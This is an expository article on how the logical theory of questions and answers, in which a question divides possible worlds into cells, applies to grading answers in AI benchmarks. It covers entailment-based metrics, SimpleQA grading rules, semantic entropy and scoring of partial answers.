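If the question asks for a name, its cells are the two columns. "The tenant signed" is true in one box of each column, so it leaves both cells open. An asker who knows that Ann is the tenant can discard the bottom row and conclude that Ann signed. An asker who wrongly believes that Ben is the tenant will conclude that Ben signed, which is another way a true reply can mislead.

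Names have the same weakness. The answer "Ann" doesn't help a courier who has never heard of her and has to collect the lease from whoever signed it. Groenendijk and Stokhof concede that their semantic answers are best only in ideal conditions, among people who share a perfect language and have encyclopedic knowledge.

The logician Maria Aloni proposed in 2001 that the context determines how an answer should identify people. Her account uses conceptual covers, which are sets of names or descriptions. In every possible world, each person must fit exactly one item in the set. For the lease, "Ann" and "Ben" form one cover, and "the tenant" and "the landlord" form another. The cover determines the cells. With names, the cells are the two columns of the table. With roles, one cell contains the two boxes where the tenant signed, and the other the two where the landlord did. "The tenant signed"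 is then a complete answer, and "Ann signed" isn't an answer at all unless the asker knows Ann's role.

In *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, Van Rooy (2003) shows how the appropriate kind of identification can change within a conversation. One answer to "Who is Cassius Clay?" is "Muhammad Ali", the boxer's later name. But if the asker can see two men, knows that one of them is Clay and has never heard of Ali, the useful reply is to point. In a quiz, "the heavyweight boxing champion" would be better than pointing, even if Ali were in the room. Van Rooy also repeats the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's example that "the President" is often a better answer to "Who appoints Supreme Court judges?" than the current President's name. An answer key should therefore state whether it requires a name or a role, or accept both.

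### What the asker has to decide

Two askers with the same beliefs can need different answers. In an example from the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg, which van Rooy retells, a traveller called Jill is about to step off a plane in Helsinki when a flight attendant asks whether she knows where she is. She replies "Helsinki," and the attendant is satisfied. If she gives the same reply to a taxi driver as she gets out of a cab in Helsinki, the driver will conclude that she doesn't really know where she is. On the plane, one cell per city is enough, but in the taxi the cells have to distinguish streets or buildings.

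Van Rooy, who now writes as Robert van Rooij, explains the difference through the decision the asker faces. A decision problem consists of the actions the asker is considering, a probability for each possible world, and a number for how good each action would be in each world. A reply resolves the problem if one action is at least as good as all the others in every world that remains possible.

Suppose an asker must decide whether to send the contract to the bank today or wait. The bank will reject it unless Ann, Ben and Cal have all signed. The numbers below come from Potts's example of an agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and they work equally well here.

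| Action | Someone didn't sign (60% likely) | All three signed (40% likely) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2 | −2 | 0.4 |
| Send it | −8 | 8 | −1.6 |

The expected value of an action is its average payoff, weighted by probability. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) = 0.4. Without more information, the asker should wait.

The true reply "Cal didn't sign" leaves four of the eight cells open, but it resolves the decision because waiting is best in all four. "Ann and Ben signed" is also true and, taken literally, leaves only two cells open, so it is the better reply by the number of open cells. It doesn't resolve the decision, because sending the contract is best if Cal signed and waiting is best if Cal didn't.

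Van Rooy also measures how much a reply is worth to the asker:

value of a reply = highest expected value after it − highest expected value before it

"Cal didn't sign" is worth 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. Learning that all three had signed would be worth 8 − 0.4 = 7.6. A standard measure in decision theory assigns value only to information that changes what someone does. The asker would have waited anyway, so "Cal didn't sign" is worth zero on that measure. Van Rooy prefers the first measure because it can also assign value to information that confirms a choice.

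The grader can take such decisions into account by keeping the same test and changing the cells. Each action corresponds to the set of worlds where it is best, and these sets form a partition if every world has exactly one best action. Here, the partition has two cells, one where all three signed and one where somebody didn't. If two actions are tied for best in some world, their sets overlap. Van Rooy uses this overlap in *Utility of Mention-Some Questions* to explain why a traveller needs to be told of only one newspaper shop.

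The main difficulty is that a grader rarely knows the asker's options, let alone the payoffs. Warstadt and colleagues set decision-based measures aside for this reason, noting that people can judge how informative a reply is without knowing what anyone will do with it. Someone may also ask who signed just to keep a record, or may have several uses for the answer. "Cal didn't sign" is enough for the bank but not for a clerk who also has to send copies to the people who signed. Unless the asker has stated the decision, it is safer to score against the original eight cells.

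### How people and language models choose extra information

People often guess what an answer is for and add information accordingly. *Why do you ask?* (Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1979 study by the psychologist Herbert Clark in which researchers phoned liquor merchants and asked, "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" Merchants were more likely to give a plain yes or no if the caller had begun with "I've got $5 to spend", and more likely to give the exact price if the caller had begun with "I want to buy some bourbon".

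Hawkins and colleagues model this as reasoning backwards from the question q to the asker's goal g:

P(g | q) ∝ P(q | g) × P(g)

A goal is more probable if it is common and if someone who had it would be likely to ask that question. In a game used to test the model, a dalmatian, a poodle, a cat and a whale were hidden behind four gates. The asker had to find one of them but could ask only about "dalmatian", "dog", "pet" or "animal", and the answerer then opened a single gate. When the question was about a dog, answerers strongly preferred to reveal the poodle, since anyone looking for the dalmatian could have asked for it by name. The model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.95, compared with 0.80 for a version that used only the question's literal meaning.

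*Relevant answers to polar questions* (Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent version of this model. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025) uses 30 short stories to see how language models compare. In one, a customer asks a barista, "Do you have iced tea?", but the café has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. "No" completely answers the question, yet only 20% of people's replies stopped there. Another 52% offered just the most useful alternative, such as the iced coffee, 18% mentioned a similar but less useful one, and 10% listed everything.

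These choices also depend on the asker's purpose, not just on similarity to the requested item. *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions* (Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins) gives an example in which someone asks for a blanket, and the available items are a pillow, a sleeping bag, bubble wrap and a carpet. The sleeping bag is the best substitute if the asker is hosting a sleepover, but the bubble wrap is better for packing a mirror. *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with pairs of stories like this, in which people changed what they offered to suit the purpose. They listed every item 3% of the time. GPT-3, an early language model, did so 42% of the time with no example to follow, and 9% of the time when given a worked example that explained the reasoning.

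In the 2025 study, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, came closer to people's choices when the researchers split up the task. In one of the best versions, the model suggested goals the asker might have and estimated how likely someone with each goal would be to ask the question. A program then used these estimates to choose a reply. This version worked better than a single prompt containing a worked example of the same reasoning.

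The model's ratings of how well one item would satisfy someone who wanted another correlated with people's ratings at 0.92. It made more mistakes when judging whether a longer reply, such as "No, but we have iced coffee", was true in the story, and versions that relied on it for this judgment tended to offer irrelevant items too often. The stories were short, and each had one clearly best alternative, so the results may not extend to askers whose goals are hard to guess.

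Another problem with using a language model to grade such replies is that its verdicts can depend on the exact wording of the prompt. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning* (2026), language models judged statements such as "the answer is as informative as is required by the context". Asking whether a model doubted the statement, rather than whether the statement was true, affected whether its final verdict matched its own reasoning. Anyone using a model as a grader should therefore try both wordings on a sample of replies and check the cases where the verdicts disagree.

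### Benchmarks without a known asker

Many benchmarks give no information about who is asking or why. A grader can still check whether a reply is true, which of the listed cells it leaves open, and whether it would mislead almost anyone. But the grader can't tell whether a description identifies the right person, how detailed the answer should be, or whether an extra fact is helpful or just padding.

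This affects a large share of test questions. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, used a language model to classify 3,580 queries from five benchmarks, allowing more than one label per query. The model labelled 76% as open-ended, 18% as missing essential information, and only 27% as calling for a specific, concise answer, such as the capital of France.

Malaviya and colleagues then added context about the asker to each query that needed it, by generating follow-up questions and picking an answer to each. For example, "Is coffee good for you?" might come with the information that the asker has high blood pressure. With this context, agreement rose by about 3 to 10 percentage points among language model graders and 3 to 5 among human graders. Graders also relied less on superficial features such as style, and the ranking of two models sometimes reversed.

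Graders may imagine an asker when none is specified, so leaving the asker out doesn't make the grading neutral. Some participants in Warstadt and colleagues' study rated a reply as relevant even though it hadn't changed their own beliefs, and the researchers suggest they may have been judging it on behalf of a generic listener. Two graders who imagine different askers can disagree about a reply even if they agree on all the facts.

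Writing a short description of the asker for each question makes these assumptions explicit. The description should include what the asker knows, any false beliefs that matter, and what the answer is for. The system being tested must normally see it too. If only the graders see it, the score shows which kind of asker the system's default answers suit. That is worth measuring, but it is a different skill from adapting to a particular person.

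The question should also sound like something that asker would write. *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI using a cross-sectional study* tested Gemini, Le Chat and ChatGPT with prompts that reflected different levels of knowledge about medical screening. Better-informed prompts produced answers that scored higher on both of the study's measures of information quality. A benchmark written by doctors could therefore overestimate the quality of the answers their patients would get.

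## Deciding by computer which cells an answer leaves open

A person can apply the five-step test to a few dozen replies, but benchmarks contain thousands. To automate the test, a program has to decide whether a reply could be true in a given cell. It can use logical proof, a small model trained to recognise when one sentence follows from another, or a large language model with written grading instructions. Proof is exact but works only on statements in a logical language. Both kinds of model can read ordinary English, but they make mistakes, and the formulas and instructions used with them often fail to distinguish replies that leave different cells open.

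### Proof

For a question with a fixed list of candidates, a program can check each cell in turn. A cell is open if its description is consistent with the reply. "Who signed?" has eight cells, so it needs eight checks. If the question doesn't limit the candidates, there may be infinitely many cells, and the program needs another method.

In 2002, ten Cate and Shan, in *Question Answering*, built one on the result described earlier, that strict answers are the sentences equivalent to ones built from instances of the question. They first turn the strict definition into an ordinary problem of logic. Let S(x) mean that x signed, and let A be the sentence to test. Make a copy of A, called A′, in which every predicate has a prime to show that it describes a second world. Then A is an answer to "Who signed?" if

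for every x, S(x) ↔ S′(x)

logically implies

A ↔ A′

where ↔ means "if and only if". In other words, whenever the same people signed in two worlds, A must be true in both or in neither. The blue-ink reply fails, because two worlds can have the same signers and different ink.

The copy also helps to explain why every answer has a paraphrase in terms of the question. By a theorem of the logician William Craig, if one statement implies another, then the first implies a third statement that implies the second and uses only vocabulary the two share. If A passes the test, then "the same people signed in both worlds, and A′ is true" implies A. The two sides of this implication share only the predicate S and the names of known people. The third statement can therefore only be about who signed and who is identical to whom, and it is equivalent to A.

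The algorithm itself starts from a set of facts and searches for the most informative answer that follows from them. If a grader enters a reply as the facts, the algorithm extracts what the reply says about the question and drops the rest. Suppose the reply is "Either Ann and Ben signed, or Ben and Cal did." The program works as follows:

1. Split the reply into its two cases. In one, Ann and Ben signed. In the other, Ben and Cal signed.
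2. Add "y did not sign" to both cases, where y is a blank.
3. Look for a name that makes both cases contradictory. "Ann" contradicts only the first case and "Cal" only the second, but "Ben" contradicts both.
4. Conclude that Ben signed, since assuming that he didn't is impossible in either case.

"Ben signed" leaves four cells open, but the reply leaves only three, so the program hasn't finished. It can add a second blank, z, and put Ann for y and Cal for z. Each case now contains a contradiction, which proves that at least one of Ann and Cal signed. Together, the two conclusions leave open the same three cells as the reply.

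A cruder program could list every possible answer and try to prove each one, which ten Cate and Shan call "horribly inefficient". With the blanks, the algorithm can wait until a contradiction shows which names are worth trying. Everything it reports is an answer that follows from the facts. For every answer that follows, it eventually reports one at least as informative.

The method of ten Cate and Shan can't always find the best answer, because there may not be one. Some facts imply that infinitely many things exist, so "There are at least n things" follows from them for every n. Each of these statements counts as an answer to any question, so there is always a more informative answer. This problem can't arise with three known candidates. ten Cate and Shan also show that Prolog, a programming language that answers queries by proof, is a special case of their method. Within its restrictions,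 Prolog gives the best answers by the partition theory's standard. One restriction is that it can't store a fact such as "Ann or Cal signed".

The main obstacle for a grader is that the question, the reply and any background facts must all be in logical form. "Ben signed, and so did Ann or Cal" is easy to translate, but "everyone except Cal got round to it eventually" takes some interpretation. The input must also specify which names and descriptions identify someone. If it doesn't specify who the tenant is, the program has to weaken "The tenant signed" to "Someone signed".

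A language model can do the translation. *From ambiguous utterances to governed reuse classes* (Spera and Garcia, 2026) describes such a system for customer service. A language model proposes possible logical readings of a customer's message, and a separate program checks which readings the company's rules allow and which cell each belongs to. "Can you do something about this fee?" might be about a waiver or a refund. These fall into different cells, so the system asks a follow-up question instead of guessing. Spera and Garcia prove that the checking always finishes and that its results comply with the rules. They do not assume that the language model's readings are correct, so a misreading can still pass the checks. A grading program with the same design would likewise assign the wrong cells, without any sign of error, if the model mistranslated a reply.

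### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two English sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, without translating them into logic, and gives a probability for each of three labels. "Entailment" means the hypothesis must be true if the premise is true, "contradiction" means it must be false if the premise is true, and "neutral" covers everything else.

*Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) points out that the neutral label covers both hypotheses that are more specific than the premise and hypotheses that add unrelated information. If the premise is "Ann signed", then "Only Ann and Ben signed" and "It rained" are both neutral. Swapping premise and hypothesis separates the two cases, because "Only Ann and Ben signed" entails "Ann signed" but "It rained" doesn't.

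Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, use both directions in a score called Context-Aware Precision, or CAP. A small language model first combines the question with the reference answer to make a full statement g, and does the same with the reply to make p. An entailment model then compares g and p in each direction. The score for one direction is

D(a → b) = P(entailment) + 0.30 × P(neutral)

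and the final score is

CAP = 0.85 × D(g → p) + 0.15 × D(p → g)

To test it, Yotkova and colleagues sorted replies into eight classes and ranked the classes by quality. Exact, equivalent and alternative correct answers share the top rank, followed by correct answers with extra true information, partial answers, correct answers with extra false information, invalid answers and contradictory answers. The dataset has 8,827 examples based on school and university test questions. A language model wrote a reply of a specified class for each example. People relabelled 1,638 of the replies and mostly agreed with the intended class.

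On the 7,827 examples reserved for testing, CAP's scores had a rank correlation of 0.604 with the intended order. The best competing metric, COMET, which was developed for machine translation, had a correlation of 0.269. When two replies came from classes of different rank, CAP scored the better one higher 77.7% of the time, compared with 61.1% for COMET and 50% for guessing. All the competing metrics measured similarity between texts, so these results don't show how CAP compares with a language model that follows grading instructions.

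The classes correspond fairly closely to the cells. The next table shows what CAP would give each class if the entailment model assigned every label correctly and with certainty, next to the averages that Yotkova and colleagues report. It assumes that the reference answer picks out exactly the true cell, except in the third row, where the question accepts several answers.

| Class | In terms of cells | CAP with perfect labels | Reported average |
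|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | the true cell, in the same words | 1 | 0.988 |
| Equivalent | the true cell, in other words | 1 | 0.846 |
| Alternative correct | a different acceptable answer | 0.300 | 0.367 |
| Correct with true extras | only the true cell open, but cut by a true detail | 0.405 | 0.501 |
| Partial | the true cell and others open | 0.895 | 0.836 |
| Correct with false extras | only the true cell open, but cut by a false detail | 0.405 | 0.392 |
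| Invalid | the true cell ruled out | 0 | 0.130 |
| Contradictory | the true cell ruled out, or the presupposition denied | 0 | 0.032 |

"Ann signed" is a partial answer. The reference entails it, and it is neutral towards the reference, so it scores 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.895. "Only Ann and Ben, in blue ink" is a complete answer. The reference is neutral towards it, and it entails the reference, so it scores 0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.405. The complete answer scores less than half as much as the partial one, although it is meant to rank higher. In the test data, CAP ranked such pairs correctly only 16% of the time. Yotkova and colleagues point out this reversal and trace it to the 0.85 weight.

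The formula also gives high scores to uninformative replies. Every statement entails a tautology, so "Either they signed or they did not" scores 0.895 too, even though it leaves all eight cells open.

Different weights can't make the formula follow the intended order. Write α for the weight that is now 0.85 and λ for the one that is now 0.30. With perfect labels, a partial answer beats a complete answer with extras by

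(2α − 1) × (1 − λ)

For any λ below 1, this is negative only if α is below one half, so only then can complete answers with true extras score higher than partial answers. But complete answers with false extras would also score higher, although the intended order puts them below partial answers. This is because, if the reference doesn't mention ink, the labels are the same whether the ink was blue or black. The reported averages for the two classes do differ, probably because the entailment model encodes some facts about the world and so detects some false extras.

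Yotkova and colleagues also ran CAP on answers that three older chatbots gave to 1,000 of the questions. People classed 235 of GPT-4o's answers as alternative correct ones. These averaged 0.316, barely above the 0.257 for its invalid answers. One would expect a low score for mention-some questions. If someone asks for three cities in Europe, "Paris, Rome and Madrid" neither entails nor contradicts "Oslo, Bern and Prague".

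The chatbots' partial answers averaged between 0.36 and 0.49, far below the 0.84 in the main dataset. This is probably partly because the artificial partial answers had to repeat part of the reference and add nothing, whereas real ones often leave something out and add something else. An answer that does both is neutral in both directions and scores 0.30. Errors also occur before the comparison, when questions and answers are turned into statements. People who checked these statements judged 90% of them correct overall, but classed about a third of those from questions with a long introduction as wrong.

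A grader can avoid much of this by using the labels without combining them into one number. It compares the reply with a description of each cell and lists as open the cells that the reply doesn't contradict. This takes one comparison per cell, which is too many when there are more than a few candidates. One comparison per candidate would mean fewer comparisons, but it would miss that "Ann or Cal signed" rules out the cells where neither signed, because the reply is neutral about each of them separately.

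### Language models as graders

Most graders now skip the entailment model and give a large language model the question, the reference answer, the reply and a page of instructions. An influential set of instructions comes from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 factual questions, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Its question writers had to fix the size of the cells in advance. They couldn't ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct, so they had to ask "which city" or "which company".

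The grading model chooses one of three grades. A reply is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, and not attempted if it does neither. If P is what the reply says and G is the reference answer, these definitions amount to:

- **Correct:** P entails G (P ⊆ G).
- **Incorrect:** P excludes G (P ∩ G = ∅).
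- **Not attempted:** P allows G but doesn't entail it.

These are the three labels of an entailment model with the reply as the premise. The main difference is that a hedged error, such as adding a wrong name with "I think", counts as incorrect even though the hedge strictly leaves the true cell open.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the test, changed some of the instructions. Both versions explain the grades with example replies to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha. The table compares some of these replies, slightly shortened.

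| Reply | Cells left open | Grade in 2024 | Grade in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sasha and malia obama" | the true cell | correct | correct |
| "Malia." | one false cell, if read exhaustively | incorrect | incorrect |
| "He has three children" | only false cells | incorrect | incorrect |
| "One is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other" | the true cell and many others | not attempted | not attempted |
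| "Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia" | the true cell and two others | incorrect | not attempted |
| "I don't know" | all | not attempted | not attempted |

The grades for "Malia." and "One is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other" make sense only if the grader treats a bare list as complete unless the speaker indicates otherwise. The two versions disagree only in the fifth row. The true cell is open, so by the 2024 definitions the reply should have been graded "not attempted", and the revision corrects this. Haas and colleagues wanted to ensure that listing several guesses never helps.

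The revision also changes how the grader treats extra information. In 2024, a correct reply had to be free of incorrect information, but the 2025 grader ignores anything that isn't part of the answer unless it contradicts the reference. A reply can therefore pass even if it includes a false statement about something else. For numbers, the reference now includes an acceptable range. If the reference is 8,282 volunteers, anything from 8,199 to 8,365 is correct, so a reply of 8,333, which was wrong under the old instructions, now passes.

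Neither version has a grade for partial answers. One question asks for the date the Colombian municipality of Tipacoque was created, which was 28 November 1968. The answer "In the 1960s" is true but leaves 3,653 dates open. By the definitions, it gets the same grade as "I don't know", because it neither contains the reference answer nor contradicts it. The instructions give no example with a decade, but they give this grade to "more than 50k" when the right number is about 120,000.

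In practice, a grading model may be harsher than the grading definitions. As a check, Wei and colleagues had a person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grading model marked 56 of the answers incorrect. Wei and colleagues read those 56 answers and agreed with 41 of the verdicts. Seven of the 41 were on incomplete answers, such as a year when the question asked for a month and year. By their definitions, a correct year on its own should have been graded "not attempted".

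Small differences in the wording of the grading instructions can make the same true reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Cortex* (2026) uses a shortened version of the instructions, in which an incomplete reply is incorrect and one too vague to make a factual claim is not attempted, so "in the 1960s" could get either grade. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a reply is correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the reference, and any reply that attempts an answer must be graded correct or incorrect. "In the 1960s" is therefore correct if a decade "covers" a date within it, and incorrect otherwise.

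Reports of the results can hide these differences. The research group Epoch AI uses the 2025 instructions, but its *SimpleQA Verified* page gives only the share of correct answers, which groups wrong answers, partial answers and silence together. Epoch AI tells models that guesses carry no penalty, so this score suits its version of the test, but it doesn't show how often a model was wrong.

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with only two of the grades. That is encouraging for typical replies, but Haas and colleagues looked for difficult ones. They had the model grade each reply ten times, with settings that made its verdicts more random, and then read the replies whose verdicts varied most. Many were correct replies with extra information, approximate numbers, claims that the information didn't exist, or hedged refusals. For one question, about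 how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, the reference answer was seven, and the reply was that the show gave no exact number but that it had been a very long time.

A grader can recover the missing category by asking the model two questions instead of one: whether the reference answer could be true if the reply is, and whether the reply settles the question. "In the 1960s" gets a "yes" and a "no", and a wrong date gets a "no" and a "yes". "I don't know" also gets a "yes" and a "no", so the grader needs to ask a third question, whether the reply rules out any possible answer, to separate a non-answer from a partial answer. The scoring rule determines how much credit a partial answer gets.

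### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

All the methods so far compare a reply with a reference answer or a list of cells that the grader already has. Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, needs neither. It measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues use it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations.

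The method samples about ten answers and puts two of them in the same group if each entails the other. It then calculates

H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c. In the simplest version, that is just the share of the sampled answers that fall into the group. If all the answers mean the same, there is one group and H is 0. The more evenly the answers spread over different groups, the higher H is.

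Two sentences that entail each other are true in exactly the same worlds, so mutual entailment is an equivalence relation and the groups partition the sampled answers. If every answer is complete and adds nothing beyond the question, two answers are in the same group exactly when they pick out the same cell. The method then recovers the cells that the model's answers pick out, without anyone listing them beforehand.

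Farquhar and colleagues used a measure called AUROC to test how well semantic entropy predicts wrong answers. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. Low entropy doesn't show that an answer is true, since a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time.

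The grouping can separate consistent answers when they differ in precision. One of Farquhar and colleagues' examples asks when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One sampled answer is "in 1998" and two are "on 1 October 1998". The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers form two groups. If these were the whole sample, H would be about 0.64, the same as if the first answer had given a different year from the other two. The method flagged the answer as a likely confabulation, although the sampled answers are consistent.

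Whether these answers belong together depends on the question's cells. If the asker wants a year, all three pick out the same cell. If the asker wants a date, "in 1998" leaves 365 cells open. Mutual entailment doesn't depend on the question. Requiring entailment in only one direction doesn't help either, because that relation isn't transitive, as with small differences in height. "In 1998" would belong with both "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998", which contradict each other.

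Real entailment models also make errors. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, compared 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris". The entailment model gave them an average similarity of only 0.29. Some programs compound such errors by chaining matches. *HEDGE* (2025), which applies the method to questions about images, puts three answers into one group if the model matches the first with the second and the second with the third. One wrong match can then merge two groups of answers that disagree.

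For short answers, the entailment model may not be worth using. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports that switching from exact matching of words to entailment lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 points on two sets of general-knowledge questions. Of 200 sampled pairs that the entailment model had merged, 8% clearly should not have been merged.

Newer methods replace mutual entailment, the grouping or both. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) represents each answer as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and groups the points by distance. General-purpose spaces of this kind are poor at telling rival answers apart, because "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" have nearly the same words and topic. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in correct answers, the original and changed versions still had an average similarity of 0.91. Kernel Language Entropy calculates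 the uncertainty from all the pairwise similarities without forming groups, so "In 1998" can be close to "1 October 1998" without counting as the same answer.

Hoche and colleagues argue that how a method compares answers matters more than how it combines those comparisons. They trained a model that takes a question and an answer together and places the answer in such a space. The training pulled correct answers to the same question together and pushed correct and incorrect ones apart. Using this comparison in existing methods improved results in 120 of 126 settings. The best version averaged an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method.

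This comes closer to the partition theory, because two answers now belong together if they agree on what the question asks, even if one is wordier or adds a detail. But the training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same. That holds for questions with a partition but not for mention-some questions, where "at the station" and "at the kiosk" are both correct. The model also learns its standard of precision from the language model that labelled the training answers. If that language model labelled "in 1998" correct wherever the reference gave a full date, the trained model will tend to treat the two as the same answer.

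### Ambiguous questions about images

Sampled answers can also differ because they answer different questions. Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and colleagues (2022), in *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, studied this in a large dataset where up to ten people answered each question about a picture. People asked what kind of shirt a picture shows might answer "blue", "child's" or "small", and all three can be true at once. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues explain the disagreement with Groenendijk and Stokhof's theory. Someone who answers "blue" has divided the possible worlds by colour, while someone who answers "child's" has divided them by the wearer's age.

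They collected 241 ambiguous pairs of an image and a question, with 1,820 answers. Annotators grouped the answers by the question each one addressed and then rewrote the original question for each group, which produced 629 clearer questions. This grouping differs from the one in semantic entropy, because "good" and "bad" belong together as answers to the same question even though they contradict each other, while "blue" and "child's" belong in different groups even though they are compatible.

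Answers here also differ in precision. When asked what time of day it was in a picture, one person answered "morning" and another "4 o'clock". When asked where a fan was, one answered "on table" and another named the left side of the kitchen counter.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained a model to write the question that a given answer addresses, and used its internal representations to sort the answers into groups. The sorting scored 79.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the annotators' groups, even though the program was given the number of groups in advance. That is only 2.7 points more than the score for putting every answer into a single group, 76.3. In a separate check, pairs of people who sorted the same answers scored about 88 against each other.

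People judged whether answers suited the original and rewritten questions. Some answers came from the right group and others from a different one. With the original questions, they accepted both about equally often. They accepted answers from the wrong group significantly less often when the questions had been rewritten, whether by people or by the model.

The same ambiguity arises in automatic grading whenever the answer key has only one reference answer. If the key for the shirt question is "child's", "blue" neither entails nor excludes it. SimpleQA's definitions would class this true and direct answer as not attempted. Rewriting the question before the test as "Is this shirt for a child or an adult?" fixes the cells, and "blue" then does leave both open.

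## Scoring partial answers

"Ann signed" and "Someone signed" are both true but incomplete answers to "Who signed?", and "Ann signed" is clearly more useful. A grader can express that difference as a ranking or as a number. *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers* ranks replies without requiring the grader to decide how much precision is worth, but it leaves many pairs unranked. A numerical formula can compare any two replies, but the grader has to choose a weight for precision, and the score may depend on how the question divides into cells.

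### Ranking true answers

Groenendijk and Stokhof count only true answers as good, and rank them first by which cells they leave open and then by how little they add beyond the question. "Ann signed" ranks above "Someone signed" because the four cells it leaves open are among the seven that "Someone signed" leaves open. If two replies tell a particular asker the same thing, the one that would be better for someone who knew nothing ranks higher. For example, if the asker already knows that the ink was blue, "Only Ann and Ben" and "Only Ann and Ben, in blue ink" add the same information, but the shorter reply ranks higher under this rule.

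Many pairs of replies remain unranked. For example, "Ann signed" and "Cal did not sign" each leave open a cell that the other rules out, so neither is better. Groenendijk and Stokhof prove that a set of good replies always contains a best one, in the sense that for any two different good replies, one is better than the other, or joining them with "and" or "or" produces a good reply that is better than both.

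"Ann signed" and "Cal did not sign" illustrate the "and" case, since together they leave only two cells open. For the "or" case, take "Only Ann and Ben, in blue ink" and "Only Ann and Ben, on a Tuesday". Both leave just the true cell open, and each adds a different detail. "Only Ann and Ben, in blue ink or on a Tuesday" leaves the same cell open and adds less than either, so it ranks above both, odd as it sounds. (The plain "Only Ann and Ben" ranks higher still.)

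The proof needs two assumptions. First, whenever two replies are available, so are their combinations with "and" and "or". A form with room for only one name breaks this assumption, because it accepts "Ann" or "Ben" but not "Ann and Ben". Second, the grader scores replies against what the asker knows, not what the asker believes. Suppose the signing was on a Tuesday in blue ink, but the asker wrongly believes that the office never uses blue ink on Tuesdays. "Ann signed, in blue ink" and "Ben signed, on a Tuesday" each fit that belief and rule out four cells. Together, the two replies contradict the belief, so in Groenendijk and Stokhof's model the combined reply adds nothing, and no best reply exists.

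If every true reply is available, the best one is the true cell, but real speakers have fewer options. Someone who knows only that Ann or Ben signed can't sincerely say more than that, so "Ann or Ben signed" may be their best reply.

The simplest numerical score is informativity, the share of cells that a reply rules out. "Ann signed" and "Cal did not sign" both score 4/8, and "Ann or Ben signed" scores 2/8. This score never reverses the ranking by open cells, because a set of cells always has more members than any proper subset of it. But it ignores unasked content and gives every cell equal weight.

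### Two formulas for a guess

The ranking doesn't cover how specific an answerer should be when unsure of the facts. A more specific answer rules out more cells but is more likely to be false. *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) illustrates this trade-off with the question of where Latif will go to law school. He has four offers, and of past applicants with the same offers, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to New York University (NYU).

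"Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses. In the formulas below, p is the guess, P(p) is its probability, n is the number of cells, and k is the number of cells the guess leaves open.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a formula in 1967 for deciding what to believe. As Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, explains, Levi starts from a weighted average of how probable a statement is and how much it says:

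α × P(p) + (1 − α) × (1 − M(p))

Here α is the weight on probability, and M(p) is high when p says little. If all cells count equally, M(p) is k/n. Dividing by α and subtracting a constant doesn't change which guess scores highest, and leaves

Levi's score = P(p) − q × k/n

where q = (1 − α)/α. Levi calls q the degree of boldness and limits it to values from 0 to 1. At q = 0, saying something less probable never pays. Above 1, a contradiction, which has no probability and leaves no cells open, would score 0 and beat declining to guess, which scores 1 − q.

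Dorst and Mandelkern multiply where Levi subtracts:

Dorst and Mandelkern's score = P(p) × J^(informativity of p)

The number J, which is at least 1, sets how much a true guess gains from being specific. A true guess that rules out nothing is worth J⁰ = 1. As the informativity of a true guess approaches 1, its value approaches J. A false guess is worth nothing. The next table applies both formulas to the law schools, with J = 5 and q = 0.9.

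| Guess | Probability | Informativity | Dorst and Mandelkern | Levi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yale" | 38% | 0.75 | 1.27 | 0.155 |
| "Yale or Harvard" | 68% | 0.50 | 1.52 | 0.230 |
| "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" | 88% | 0.25 | 1.32 | 0.205 |
| "One of the four" | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.100 |

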